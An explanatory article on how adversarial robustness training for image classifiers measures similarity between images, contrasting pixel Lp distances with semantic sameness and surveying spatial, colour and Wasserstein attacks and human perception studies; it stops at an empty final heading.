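# Similarity Measures in Robustness Training: Pixel Distance and Semantic Similarity of Images

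## How robustness training uses a distance between images

Robustness training methods teach an image classifier, a program that assigns an image a label such as "dog" or "truck", to keep its answer when the image changes in ways that should not matter. Classifiers are now usually neural networks. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that neural networks that label ordinary photographs correctly can mislabel the same photographs after a change too small for a person to notice. Researchers have since tried to correct this weakness through training, which requires a rule for deciding which altered images still count as the same. The usual rule subtracts one image from the other, measures the size of the difference, and treats the images as the same if that distance is below a threshold. This rule is exact and takes very little computation, but its results fairly often differ from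 people's judgments about which images look alike and which show the same thing.

### An image as a list of numbers

A colour image is a grid of pixels, and each pixel holds three numbers, for red, green and blue. Image files usually store these as whole numbers from 0 to 255, which researchers divide by 255 so that every value lies between 0 and 1. Researchers in this field often run tests on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Each CIFAR-10 image is 32 by 32 pixels, so it is a list of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. Subtracting one image's list from another's, value by value, gives the difference $\delta$. A pixel distance is any distance computed directly from $\delta$.

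Most pixel distances in use are Lp norms, a family of ways to measure the size of a change. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, give the general formula

$$\|\delta\|_p = \Big(\sum_i |\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

and work with three members of the family:

- L0 is the number of values that changed, however much each of them changed. The formula breaks down at p = 0, so this is a convention. Carlini and Wagner count changed pixels instead of changed values, and a pixel counts once if any of its three colours differs.
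- L2 is ordinary Euclidean length: square every change, add up the squares, take the square root.
- L-infinity is the largest single change. It stays the same whether one value changed by that amount or all of them did.

Suppose every value of a CIFAR-10 image changes by 8/255, which is eight steps on the original scale. The L-infinity size of the change is 8/255, or about 0.031. Its L2 size is 0.0314 × √3,072, about 1.74, and its L0 size is 3,072, the maximum. If instead one black pixel of the original image turns white, three values go from 0 to 1, so the L-infinity size is 1, the L2 size is √3, about 1.73, and the L0 size is 3. The two changes are practically equal in L2, but the single-pixel change is about 32 times larger in L-infinity and about a thousand times smaller in L0. L2 size also depends on the image's resolution. The same shift of 8/255 applied to a colour image of 224 by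 224 pixels still has L-infinity size 0.031, but its L2 size rises to about 12.2.

### From true labels to a radius

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a model give a wrong answer. The alteration can be too small to see. Carlini and Wagner caused misclassifications in Inception v3, a well-known network for the thousand-class photograph collection ImageNet, by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, which moves a value by 1/255.

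Calling a classifier's output "wrong" presupposes a right answer for the altered image. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) define that answer with a labelling oracle, a function O that gives every possible image its true label, or a "garbage" label if people could not classify it. In practice, the oracle's label is the one that a group of human labellers agrees on. If f is the classifier, an adversarial example in the broadest sense is any image x* constructed so that f(x*) ≠ O(x*). This definition is hard to fault but close to useless as a working tool, because people would have to label every candidate image in the search for adversarial examples, and training runs through millions of candidates.

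Researchers therefore replace the oracle with a distance. Under the definition that Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) describe as typical in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, an altered image x' is an adversarial example if D(x, x') ≤ ε and the model misclassifies it. D is a measure of similarity, commonly an Lp norm, and the radius ε is the largest distance allowed from the original image x. This definition assumes that no change up to size ε alters the true label. Tramèr and colleagues state this assumption explicitly as O(x') = O(x) for every x' within the radius.

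Researchers substitute an Lp norm for semantic similarity as a matter of convenience, and they openly acknowledge this. Modas (2022), in *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers*, calls formalising adversarial examples an ill-posed problem because perceptibility is subjective, and describes the norm as a proxy for it. *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers* (2022) gives a similar account. The underlying aim is to assign the same class to images with the same semantic content, but judging content would require a human, so the Lp norm serves as a substitute.

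The images within the radius make up the perturbation set of x. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, informally define it as the examples "considered to be equivalent to x", and write the common version as $S(x) = \{x+\delta : \|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon\}$. In a space of 3,072 dimensions, this set is a ball for L2 and a cube with sides of length 2ε for L-infinity, although researchers call the cube a "ball" too.

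A radius can be too large. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out that an attacker who can change every value by more than 0.5 can turn any photograph into a uniform grey square, from which no classifier could recover the label. The usual radii for CIFAR-10 are far smaller, 8/255 in L-infinity and 0.5 in L2, and *VanillaBench* (2026), a comparison of robust and ordinary classifiers, still uses both. Neither radius allows every image that the other allows. A corner of the L-infinity cube is 1.74 from the centre in L2 distance, well outside the L2 ball, while the L2 ball includes images in which a single value has changed by 0.5, sixteen times the cube's limit. Robustness within one set therefore does not guarantee robustness to images found only in the other. *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review with an accompanying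 test framework, lists reliance on a single Lp norm as one of the structural faults in how the field evaluates its defences.

Even attacks of radius 8/255 are sometimes visible. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) reports how far such attacks moved images according to LPIPS, a distance computed by a neural network. The average was 0.067, compared with 0.006 for re-encoding an image as a nearly lossless JPEG and 0.074 for cropping two pixels and resizing. By this measure, the attack changes an image about as much as a harmless crop does, and a viewer who looks closely can find it on a minority of the images.

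### Training on the worst image in the set

Ordinary training adjusts a network's parameters, θ, to make its average loss small. The loss L(θ, x, y) is a number that grows as the network gives less probability to the correct label y. Adversarial training does the same with the worst image in each perturbation set. Mądry and colleagues write it as

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

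where S is the set of permitted differences and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the data. The formula is easiest to read from the inside. For one image and the current parameters, the maximum picks out the permitted change that raises the loss most. The minimum then selects parameters for which even that change does little harm. If the inner maximum is small enough for some image, no permitted change can fool the model on it, whatever algorithm an attacker uses. Nine years later *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) starts from the same inner maximisation over an Lp ball.

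The label y stays the same for every perturbation δ in S. Training therefore uses the distance to decide which images get the original image's label, and no one checks whether that label is still correct.

Finding the exact maximum is infeasible for networks of useful size. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) note in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that computing Lp robustness is NP-hard in general. The standard approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD), which works as follows.

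1. Start from a random point in the perturbation set of x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. For each of the 3,072 values, the gradient gives the direction in which the loss rises, and how steeply.
3. Take a step. In the L-infinity version, move every value by a fixed amount α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Project: if the new image lies outside the perturbation set, replace it with the nearest image inside.
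5. Repeat from step 2 a fixed number of times, then train on the image at which the process ends.

One round is $x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$, where Π is the projection. The procedure increases the loss, and is called "descent" because it decreases the negative of the loss. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues took seven steps of 2/255 with a radius of 8/255. On the 0 to 255 scale, a pixel value of 120 in the original image may range from 112 to 128. If the random start puts it at 117 and the gradient stays positive, it moves through 119, 121, 123, 125 and 127. The sixth step would take it to 129, but the projection returns it to 128, and it is at 128 again after the seventh.

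The fast gradient sign method, an older attack that needs less computation, takes a single step of the full size ε. Mądry and colleagues found that when ε is large, networks trained on the images it produces overfit to that narrow set and have no robustness against PGD.

After the inner search, an ordinary training step updates the parameters using the altered image. By Danskin's theorem, for sufficiently smooth functions, the gradient at the worst point gives a valid direction for lowering the maximum loss. Neural networks do not meet the theorem's conditions exactly, and PGD only approximates the worst point, so the case for the method is mostly empirical. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The searches ended in different places but with very similar losses. They acknowledge that an isolated, much worse point could still exist where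 gradients fail to find it. The method takes considerably more computation than ordinary training, because building each image requires seven gradient computations before the one that updates the parameters.

Their CIFAR-10 network correctly labelled 87.3% of unaltered test images, compared with 95.2% after ordinary training, and 45.8% after a 20-step PGD attack. The second figure is its robust accuracy, the share of test images still classified correctly after the strongest attack tried inside the perturbation set. Because an attack can miss changes that would fool the network, this measurement can overstate the true robust accuracy but not understate it. By 2018, Gilmer and colleagues could cite 18 proposed defences whose reported figures fell under better attacks. In early 2025, *Position* (2025), an assessment of a decade of such research, still called robustness to Lp changes a largely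 unsolved "toy" problem. The robust models in *VanillaBench* reach between 27% and 64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the 8/255 radius.

### Why the Lp norms became standard

The choice of distance determines how step 4, the projection, is computed. For an L-infinity ball, the projection clips each value to the interval from $x_i - \epsilon$ to $x_i + \epsilon$. For an L2 ball, it scales δ down to length ε if δ is longer than that. For an L0 ball, it keeps the largest changes, as many as the radius allows, and undoes the others. All three projections take negligible time compared with computing the gradient.

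PGD also clamps every value to the range from 0 to 1 so that the result is an image. The original values already lie in that range, so clamping never moves a value further from its original and cannot increase any Lp norm of the difference.

*Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations* (Wong, Schmidt and Kolter, 2019) uses the Wasserstein distance instead of an Lp norm, which requires much more computation. This distance measures how much brightness must move between pixels, and how far, to turn one image into the other, so a small shift of the whole picture gives a small distance. Computing it exactly means solving an optimisation problem whose variables number the square of the values in the image, about 9.4 million for 3,072 values. PGD would also have to solve a projection problem of similar size at every step for every image. Wong and colleagues instead used an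 approximate projection that moves brightness only to nearby pixels. Their attack cut a standard CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy from 94.7% to 3% at a radius equivalent to moving a tenth of the brightness by one pixel, and adversarial training against it raised accuracy under the attack to 76%.

Adversarial training can therefore use a set not defined by an Lp norm, as long as one can project onto it quickly and correctly. Correctness was a problem for Wasserstein balls too. *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses* (2020) found that clamping can move an image back outside the ball. With stronger attacks, the images exceeded the permitted radius by 50% on average, and in some cases by more than 200%.

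Provable guarantees were the other attraction. A certificate is a proof that no image in the perturbation set changes the model's answer, so it does not depend on how hard anyone has searched. *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (2017) gives such a bound for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits: an error of at most 5.8% under any attack within its L-infinity radius. That method was too expensive for ImageNet. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, reached ImageNet by a different route. They add random Gaussian noise to an image many times, run an ordinary classifier on every noisy copy, and return the most frequent label. If that label has probability $p_A$ under noise of standard deviation σ, and the runner-up has probability $p_B$, the answer cannot change within an L2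 distance of

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, $p_A$ = 0.9 and $p_B$ = 0.1, R comes to 0.64. In practice one estimates the probabilities by sampling, so the guarantee holds with very high probability and not with certainty. Cohen and colleagues obtained a certified accuracy of 49% on ImageNet at radius 0.5.

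They also proved that the region one can guarantee from these probabilities alone is exactly an L2 ball. The L2 norm therefore comes from the mathematics of Gaussian noise rather than from human vision. Wong and colleagues observed in 2019 that researchers had trained and evaluated certificates for multi-layer networks only on L-infinity and L2 balls. When they tried to extend one family of certificates to the Wasserstein ball, they obtained no useful bounds.

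The people who set these conventions did not claim that the norms match perception. Carlini and Wagner wrote in 2016 that "no distance metric is a perfect measure of human perceptual similarity", and they left constructing a good one to future work. Mądry and colleagues also called for more comprehensive notions of perceptual similarity. *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026) still describes the relationship between the norms and human perception as not straightforward.

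Carlini and colleagues defend the Lp setting on other grounds. They grant that it is highly limited, but argue that it is well defined, so an experiment can refute a claim about it. They add that a model that fails against small Lp changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too. This is a good argument for testing with Lp norms, but a weaker one for training with them. A test can be too narrow without harming the model, whereas the perturbation set used in training determines which images the model must treat alike.

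In a harsher critique, Gilmer and colleagues counted well over fifty papers that follow the standard rules but could not find a compelling real attack in which the attacker needs the change to be undetectable. In one of their examples, someone who illegally streams a boxing match can crop the picture or film it off a television screen, and the viewers will not mind.

### Three relations that all pass for sameness

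The boxing example shows that "the same image" has more than one meaning. Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers by what they must preserve. One may make only changes that a person cannot detect. Another may change a picture of a particular person in any way, provided it is clearly still that person. A third may submit any picture of a cat, and no particular cat is required. Behind these lie three relations between two images:

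- They are indistinguishable if a person comparing them cannot tell them apart. The answer depends partly on how long the person looks and how motivated they are to find a difference.
- They have the same label if the labelling oracle puts them in one class. The answer depends on which classes there are.
- They have the same subject if they show the same individual thing, whatever the viewpoint, the light or the background.

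Three pairs of photographs show how the relations come apart.

| Pair | Indistinguishable | Same label | Same subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two views of one dog | No | Yes | Yes |
| Two dogs of one breed | No | Yes | No |
| A caterpillar and the butterfly it became | No | Depends on the classes | Yes |

Photographs of the same dog from the front and from behind agree in few pixel values, and they are much farther apart than a radius of 8/255. Two dogs of one breed should get the same label from a breed classifier but different labels from a system that looks for lost pets. "Same subject" is not simply a stricter form of "same label", because two photographs of one subject, such as an insect as a caterpillar and later as a butterfly, can need different labels. CIFAR-100, a companion to CIFAR-10 with a hundred classes, has separate classes for caterpillars and butterflies. A model that gave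 both photographs of the insect the same label would be wrong on CIFAR-100 but right if the classes were species.

Photographs of two different subjects could also be indistinguishable, for example if they show two puppies from one litter in the same pose on the same blanket. Indistinguishable photographs nearly always share a label, because a labeller who sees no difference has no reason to answer differently. The exceptions lie at the borders between classes. If someone fades a photograph of a dog into a photograph of a cat through hundreds of invisible steps, the label has to change at some step.

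Adversarial training with an Lp ball requires the same label for every image in the perturbation set. The justification is that a small enough ball contains only images that people can hardly distinguish from the original, so they should share its label. The formula does not include the subject of the image, so a network that solved the min-max problem perfectly at 8/255 could still fail to recognise the same dog from behind.

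Contrastive training, which usually works without labels, also needs a rule for which images count as the same, because it trains a network to give those images similar internal representations and other images dissimilar ones. Usually, images count as the same if they are randomly cropped and recoloured copies of one photograph, however far apart their pixels are.

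## Images that are far apart in pixels but show the same thing

Cropping a photograph moves its contents to new positions, but a pixel distance compares only values at the same position. Moving the contents by even one pixel can therefore produce a very large distance. A slight change of lighting can have the same effect.

### A one-pixel shift and a little more light

A 32 by 32 colour image of alternating black and white vertical stripes, each one pixel wide, looks the same to a viewer after the pattern shifts one pixel to the right. But every black pixel turns white and every white pixel turns black, so all 3,072 values change by 1. No two images of this size can be farther apart in any Lp norm. The L-infinity distance is 1, the L0 distance is 3,072, and the L2 distance is √3,072, about 55.4. A plain grey square, with every value at 0.5, is only half as far from the original in L2, at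 27.7. Shifting the stripes one more pixel restores the original image, so the distance drops to zero.

In photographs, neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values, which limits how much a small shift changes the pixel distance. Pixel distance is still a poor guide to how much a shift matters. *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses* reports L2 distances for several simple changes, averaged over the CIFAR-10 test images. A shift of 5% of the width, about a pixel and a half, gave nearly three times the L2 distance of the mildest blur. Yet the shift barely changed an ordinary classifier's accuracy (from 94.8% to 94.5%), while the blur cut it to 35.1%. Quadrupling the shift only doubled the L2 distance.

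The second example is a CIFAR-10 photograph with no value above 0.9, brightened by adding 0.1 to every value. It looks like the same scene with slightly more light. Its L-infinity distance from the original is 0.1, about three times the usual radius of 8/255, and its L2 distance is 5.5, eleven times the usual 0.5. An L2 ball around the original large enough to include the brighter photograph would also include every version of the original in which ten black pixels have turned white.

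### No value of p fits what people notice

Another Lp norm might have done better. Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, tested the whole family at once. They had surveyed 32 papers on attacks and found that 27 used pixel norms, about half of them because earlier papers had.

Sixty-eight people recruited online viewed three photographs, of a panda, a macaw and a cat, at 299 by 299 pixels. Each photograph could be changed in ten ways, including scattered red dots, a rectangle in the centre, a change to every pixel value, and the noise from two standard attacks. Participants strengthened a change one step at a time and submitted the image when they could just notice a difference from the original. Four extra trials, in which the picture suddenly became very noisy, were used to identify people who were clicking without looking. After these people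 were excluded, 42 participants remained.

If some norm matched perception, all the just-noticeable versions of one photograph would be equally far from it in that norm. A change that alters s values by the amount a each has an Lp size of $a\,s^{1/p}$, wherever those values are in the image. So if an Lp norm matched perception, two changes to the same number of values would become noticeable at the same a. On the cat photograph, Sen and colleagues altered 288 red values either at random positions or around the eyes. The median participant noticed the scattered changes at 62 steps on the 0 to 255 scale, and the changes around the eyes at 37. No p above zero can account for this difference. L0 also fails to match perception, because it ignores how much each value changes.

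The common norms also failed individually. On the macaw, people noticed PGD noise at a median L2 distance of 1,049 (on the 0 to 255 scale), but they noticed a change that pulled every value towards mid-grey only at 4,402. Sen and colleagues also rejected three alternatives: the Wasserstein distance, a distance between a neural network's internal representations, and SSIM, a formula that compares brightness, contrast and local structure. The 3-norm was the least bad measure they tried.

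The study is good evidence against pixel norms as a model of what people can detect, but it used only three photographs, and the participants knew the original and watched the change grow. None of the ten changes moved or rotated anything. The study also did not measure when people stop seeing the same animal, which presumably takes a much larger change.

### Rotating, shifting and warping

Researchers have built attacks directly from changes that leave the content alone. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, use about the simplest set possible. They rotate the image by an angle θ around its centre and then shift it, so that the pixel at position (u, v) moves to

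$$u' = u\cos\theta - v\sin\theta + \delta u, \qquad v' = u\sin\theta + v\cos\theta + \delta v$$

The set allows rotations up to 30° and shifts up to roughly 10% of the image in each direction, which is 3 pixels for CIFAR-10. A 30° tilt is easy to see, but the set includes it because the label stays the same.

An attacker who rotates and shifts an image chooses only three numbers instead of 3,072, and so can feasibly try all 775 combinations in a grid. The worst combinations cut a standard CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy from 92.6% to 2.8%, and an ImageNet classifier's from 76.0% to 31.4%. Adversarial training on an L-infinity ball gave almost no protection on CIFAR-10, where accuracy under attack was 6.0%. On MNIST it reduced accuracy under attack to 1.2%, compared with 26.0% for the standard network. To check whether part of the drop came from image content lost at the edges, Engstrom and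 colleagues added a black border so that nothing fell outside the frame, but accuracy still fell sharply.

Gradient search works well inside Lp balls but badly for rotations and shifts. After 200 gradient steps the CIFAR-10 classifier still had 62.7% accuracy, whereas trying ten random combinations of angle and shift brought it down to 20.1%. The loss has many shallow peaks as a function of angle and shift, and the search gets stuck on them. For adversarial training, Engstrom and colleagues therefore drew ten random versions of each image and trained on the one with the highest loss. This took about six times as long as ordinary training and raised worst-case accuracy to about 70% on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet it reached 53%, compared with 33% for training on random rotations and shifts without picking the worst.

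Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*, let every pixel move separately. Each pixel of the new image gets a displacement, an arrow to the place in the original from which it takes its colour. The attack, called stAdv, then looks for the field of arrows f that minimises

$$L_{adv}(x, f) + \tau L_{flow}(f)$$

The first term falls as the classifier's output moves towards the label the attacker wants. The second adds up the differences between the displacements of neighbouring pixels, so it is zero when the whole picture shifts uniformly and large when the picture is torn. The formula penalises uneven movement but sets no radius or other limit on it.

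The attack succeeded more than 98% of the time on two ordinary CIFAR-10 networks. On versions of those networks trained with PGD at 8/255, it succeeded 49% and 32% of the time. Pixel training helped considerably, but it helped more against a pixel attack with the same 8/255 radius, which succeeded 21% and 14% of the time. Xiao and colleagues also showed 93 people an original photograph and its warped copy side by side for two seconds and asked which looked more realistic. Over 2,740 judgements, people chose the warped copy 47% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The warps seem to have left no obvious traces, but people were asked only about realism, so the two pictures may not have looked identical to them.

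### Changing the colours

Hosseini and Poovendran (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, describe each pixel by its hue (position on the colour wheel), saturation (how colourful it is) and value (brightness). They shift the hue of all pixels by one random amount and the saturation by another, but leave the value unchanged. The attack tries up to 1,000 such shifts, starting with small changes of saturation. It reduced a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 93.6% to 5.7%, and a single random change of hue was enough to make the network misclassify more than 14% of the images. The accuracy of the robust network of Mądry and colleagues fell from 87.3% to 8.4%. A network trained on randomly recoloured images had 69.1% accuracy under the attack.

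The argument for this set rests on the psychological claim that people name objects by shape more than by colour. That is reasonable for the ships and trucks of CIFAR-10, but it would fail for a classifier that separates ripe from unripe fruit. Hosseini and Poovendran relied on their own impression that the objects stayed recognisable. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for having people evaluate attacks of this kind, includes their method in its experiments and screens participants for colour blindness.

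*Functional Adversarial Attacks* (Laidlaw and Feizi, 2019) describes a more flexible version, which applies a single function to the colour of every pixel. Pixels that shared a colour before still match afterwards, and edges and shading survive. One constraint limits how far any colour may move, and a penalty encourages similar colours to move in similar ways, so if green gets lighter, yellow-green should too. Laidlaw and Feizi measure the movement in CIELUV, a colour space in which equal distances look roughly equal to people, because the same attack in ordinary red, green and blue produced conspicuous bright green patches. The method, ReColorAdv, reduced a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy to 3.0%. Converting the images to greyscale first, an obvious defence, lowered accuracy both with and without an attack.

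### Paying for movement: the Wasserstein distance

Rotation and recolouring each cover one kind of change. The Wasserstein distance is more general, because it charges for moving brightness whatever the pattern of the movement. With each image's total brightness scaled to 1, it is

$$d_W(x, y) = \min_{\Pi \ge 0} \sum_{i,j} \Pi_{ij} C_{ij}$$

where $\Pi_{ij}$ is the brightness moved from pixel i to pixel j, $C_{ij}$ is the distance between those pixels, and the movements together must turn x into y. Small shifts are therefore cheap, but Wong and colleagues show with a six-pixel image that other changes become expensive. Turning the whole picture slightly greyer is small in L-infinity but large in Wasserstein distance, because brightness has to travel halfway across the image.

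In the stripe example, all the brightness moves by one pixel, so the distance is 1. This is a sensible figure, but the main CIFAR-10 results of Wong and colleagues use a radius of 0.1. The shifted stripes lie at ten times that distance, so a network could be perfectly robust within the radius and still fail on them.

Brightness causes a different problem because the formula scales total brightness to 1, so dimming an image adds no distance. *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses* divides every value in the MNIST test images by 30. The dimmed images are at distance zero from the originals, and the network trained against Wasserstein attacks misclassified 86% of them. The paper corrects this by requiring total brightness to stay the same, but that also puts the photograph brightened by 0.1 outside the set at every radius.

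The same paper's stronger attack takes larger steps and uses the size of the gradient as well as its sign. At a radius of about 0.1, it cut the accuracy of the CIFAR-10 network that Wong and colleagues had trained from 82% to 20%. A network retrained against this attack did better within the set. Outside the set, it was less accurate than an ordinary network on shifted CIFAR-10 images, mainly because it was already ten points worse on unaltered images. It was much more accurate than the ordinary network on blurred images (69.5% against 35.1% for the mildest blur) and somewhat more accurate on images rotated by 20°.

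Robustness to pixel-norm attacks gives some protection against Wasserstein attacks. Under the original Wasserstein attack, the accuracy of a network with a proven L-infinity guarantee fell only from 66% to 61%, although it was poor to begin with. Wong and colleagues tried to extend certificates to the Wasserstein ball but failed, because such proofs start from the range of values that each pixel can take. Moving one pixel's brightness to its neighbours adds little Wasserstein distance, so even a small ball allows each single pixel almost any value, and these ranges are too wide for the proof to work.

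### Training on several sets at once

If each set covers one kind of change, the direct remedy is to write down several sets $S_1, \dots, S_m$ and train on the worst image in any of them:

$$\max_{i} \; \max_{x' \in S_i} L(\theta, x', y)$$

Florian Tramèr and Dan Boneh proposed training against several sets of perturbations, each defined by a different norm, in 2019, and Pratyush Maini and colleagues developed the idea further. The simplest version runs a separate attack for each set and trains on the result with the highest loss. Maini and colleagues combine the attacks into one that tries a move for every norm at each step and keeps the move that raises the loss most. The amount of computation grows with the number of sets. With seven steps per attack, the simple version needs 21 gradient computations for three sets, instead of seven for one, before each update of the parameters.

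A union of two sets of changes also leaves out images that combine both kinds of change. Suppose an image has two grey pixels, both at 0.8. One set lets each value change by up to 0.03, and the other multiplies all values by one factor between 0.9 and 1.1. Multiplying both pixels by 1.1 gives 0.88, and then adding 0.03 to the first and subtracting 0.03 from the second gives 0.91 and 0.85. The first set excludes this image because both values are more than 0.03 from 0.8. The second excludes it because a single factor would keep the two pixels equal. Laidlaw and Feizi prove that such images exist for every greyscale image that is not too dark. In their experiments, ReColorAdv combined with other attacks reduced a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy to 3.6%, even after adversarial training. Engstrom and colleagues also found that the damage from rotations and from pixel changes roughly adds up.

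One could add the combinations to the list, but it would still contain only changes that someone had thought of. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) measured how networks handle changes they were not trained on. They trained 48 networks, each against one of eight attacks. Three of the attacks were limited by Lp norms. The others were a smooth warp, changes to the frequencies that JPEG files store, a patterned noise, and simulated fog and snow that an optimiser arranges to do the most harm. The optimised snowflakes were fainter than random ones but caused more errors.

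They score a network M against an attack A by its accuracy at six strengths, relative to the best accuracy that training against that very attack achieves:

$$\text{UAR}(A) = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \text{Acc}(A, \epsilon_k, M)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \text{ATA}(A, \epsilon_k)}$$

Here Acc is the network's accuracy against an attack, and ATA is the best accuracy achieved by training against that attack. A score near 100 means the network does about as well as if its designers had known the attack in advance. On a hundred ImageNet classes, an ordinary network averaged 14.0 over six attacks other than L2 and L-infinity. L-infinity training raised this average to at most 42.3, at a radius of 4/255. Increasing the radius to 32/255 lowered the average to 31.8, though it raised the score against L-infinity attacks from 72.1 to 88.1. L2 training did best, averaging 50.7, but lowered accuracy on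 unaltered images by ten points.

Training on a pixel ball protects against changes outside it, but only about half as well as training against the attack itself, and beyond some point a larger ball weakens that protection. Kang and colleagues add that training against more attacks does not easily improve it.

### Everyday edits and pretrained encoders

The classifiers in these experiments are old and mostly small. Many image systems now start from an encoder, a network that is trained on a very large collection of pictures and turns each image into a vector called an embedding. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested six encoders from two families, OpenAI's CLIP (2021) and Meta's DINOv2 (2023), with nine everyday changes such as JPEG compression, brightness, contrast, blur and fog.

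A CLIP model labelled 68.4% of ImageNet photographs correctly. Its accuracy averaged 66.3% when the brightness varied, 65.1% under JPEG compression and 59.0% when the photographs were distorted to look as if seen through frosted glass. A classifier built on the largest DINOv2 encoder labelled 86.6% of the original photographs correctly, and its average accuracy never fell below 82.2% on the altered ones. On photographs of food, simulated frost lowered the accuracy of the CLIP model by 12.7 points and that of the DINOv2 classifier by 9.1 points.

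These losses are far smaller than those from the attacks, but the two kinds of test are not comparable. Liu and colleagues averaged over five evenly spaced strengths of each change and did not search for the worst one. An average can hide much larger losses. The CIFAR-10 classifier that fell to 2.8% under the worst rotation and shift still scored 60.9% when Engstrom and colleagues chose the rotation and shift at random. The nine changes also include no shift or rotation of the whole image.

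Liu and colleagues also measured how far the embeddings move, using the radius of the smallest ball that contains the embeddings of all altered versions of an image. On a scale from 0 to 1, JPEG compression gave an average radius of 0.084 for a CLIP encoder and 0.038 for a DINOv2 encoder of the same size. The order reversed for out-of-focus blur, with 0.108 for CLIP and 0.146 for DINOv2. Accuracy fell roughly linearly as the radius grew.

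To reduce the movement, they trained CLIP further on 20,000 photographs, pulling the embedding of each JPEG-compressed copy towards that of the original while holding the embeddings of unaltered images in place. The compressed copies' embeddings moved closer to those of the originals, and accuracy on unaltered images hardly changed. This method needs no pixel radius, but someone still has to specify the type of edit in advance.

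## Images that are close in pixels but show different things

Changing 20 of the 784 pixels in a handwritten 3 can turn it into a 5. Tramèr and colleagues show such a pair of MNIST digits. The two images lie within a typical L0 radius of each other, so a network that is perfectly robust within that radius must classify both as 3.

### Two opposite failures

The altered digit is an invariance-based adversarial example: a small change that alters the true label but leaves the model's answer as it was. The more familiar failure is the sensitivity-based adversarial example, a small change that leaves the true label alone but changes the model's answer. For a classifier f, a labelling oracle O and a correctly classified image x, the definitions are:

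- sensitivity-based: $f(x^*) \ne f(x)$ and $\|x^*-x\| \le \epsilon$
- invariance-based: $f(x^*) = f(x)$, $O(x^*) \ne O(x)$ and $\|x^*-x\| \le \epsilon$, where $O(x^*)$ must be a real class and not "garbage"

If the usual assumption holds and no change up to size ε alters the true label, no invariance-based examples exist within the radius.

Jörn-Henrik Jacobsen and colleagues introduced invariance-based examples in 2019 without limiting the size of the change. They looked for images that leave one of the network's intermediate layers unchanged. Tramèr and colleagues require only that the network's final answer stay the same, so they need a limit. Without it, any digit that a network misreads as an 8 would count as an attack on every 8 in the collection.

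Robust accuracy does not reflect this kind of failure because it is calculated using the label of the original image. If a 3 is altered to show a 5, a network that still answers "3" is counted as correct.

### Asking people what they see

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, tested whether a small pixel distance between two images guarantees that people see the same thing in both. They recruited 399 people online, 201 for a study of L0 and 99 each for L2 and L-infinity. Asking people how similar two images are would have been ambiguous, so they showed the originals and the altered copies to separate groups. Each participant chose one of ten labels for each of 25 images and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. If the groups disagree about what an image shows, the original and the copy are not similar in the sense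 that matters for classification.

Each study had three groups. One saw unaltered images and another saw images that an attack had altered to fool a network. The third saw images altered by about the same distance, but in a way meant to mislead people as well. The networks under attack were the robust MNIST and CIFAR-10 models of Mądry and colleagues. These are the shares of correct labels:

| Collection and distance | Unaltered | Altered to fool the network | Altered to fool people too |
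|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, L0, just under 5% of pixels | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 of 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity of 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

People gave a label other than the original for 97%, 43% and 64% of the images designed to mislead them. The MNIST result is the clearest. A member of the team redrew 75 digits by hand in a photo editor, changing as few pixels as possible, and the participants who misread them were confident (4.19 out of 5), so they evidently saw a different digit.

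The CIFAR-10 results are harder to interpret. The algorithm that altered the photographs started from a version with low structural similarity (SSIM) to the original and then searched for a change that fooled the network. No step in this procedure draws a different object. Participants' confidence fell to about 3, which suggests that many were guessing at a degraded image. The distances were also large. An L2 distance of 6 is twelve times the usual CIFAR-10 radius, and an L∞ distance of 0.1 is about three times the usual 8/255. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that smaller thresholds might make it impossible to fool people.

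They also show that replacing an Lp norm with SSIM, which gives identical images a score of 1, would not solve the problem. A picture in which they swapped the faces of the actors Judi Dench and Daniel Craig scored 0.95 against the original, while the original with random noise added scored only 0.87.

### Turning one digit into another

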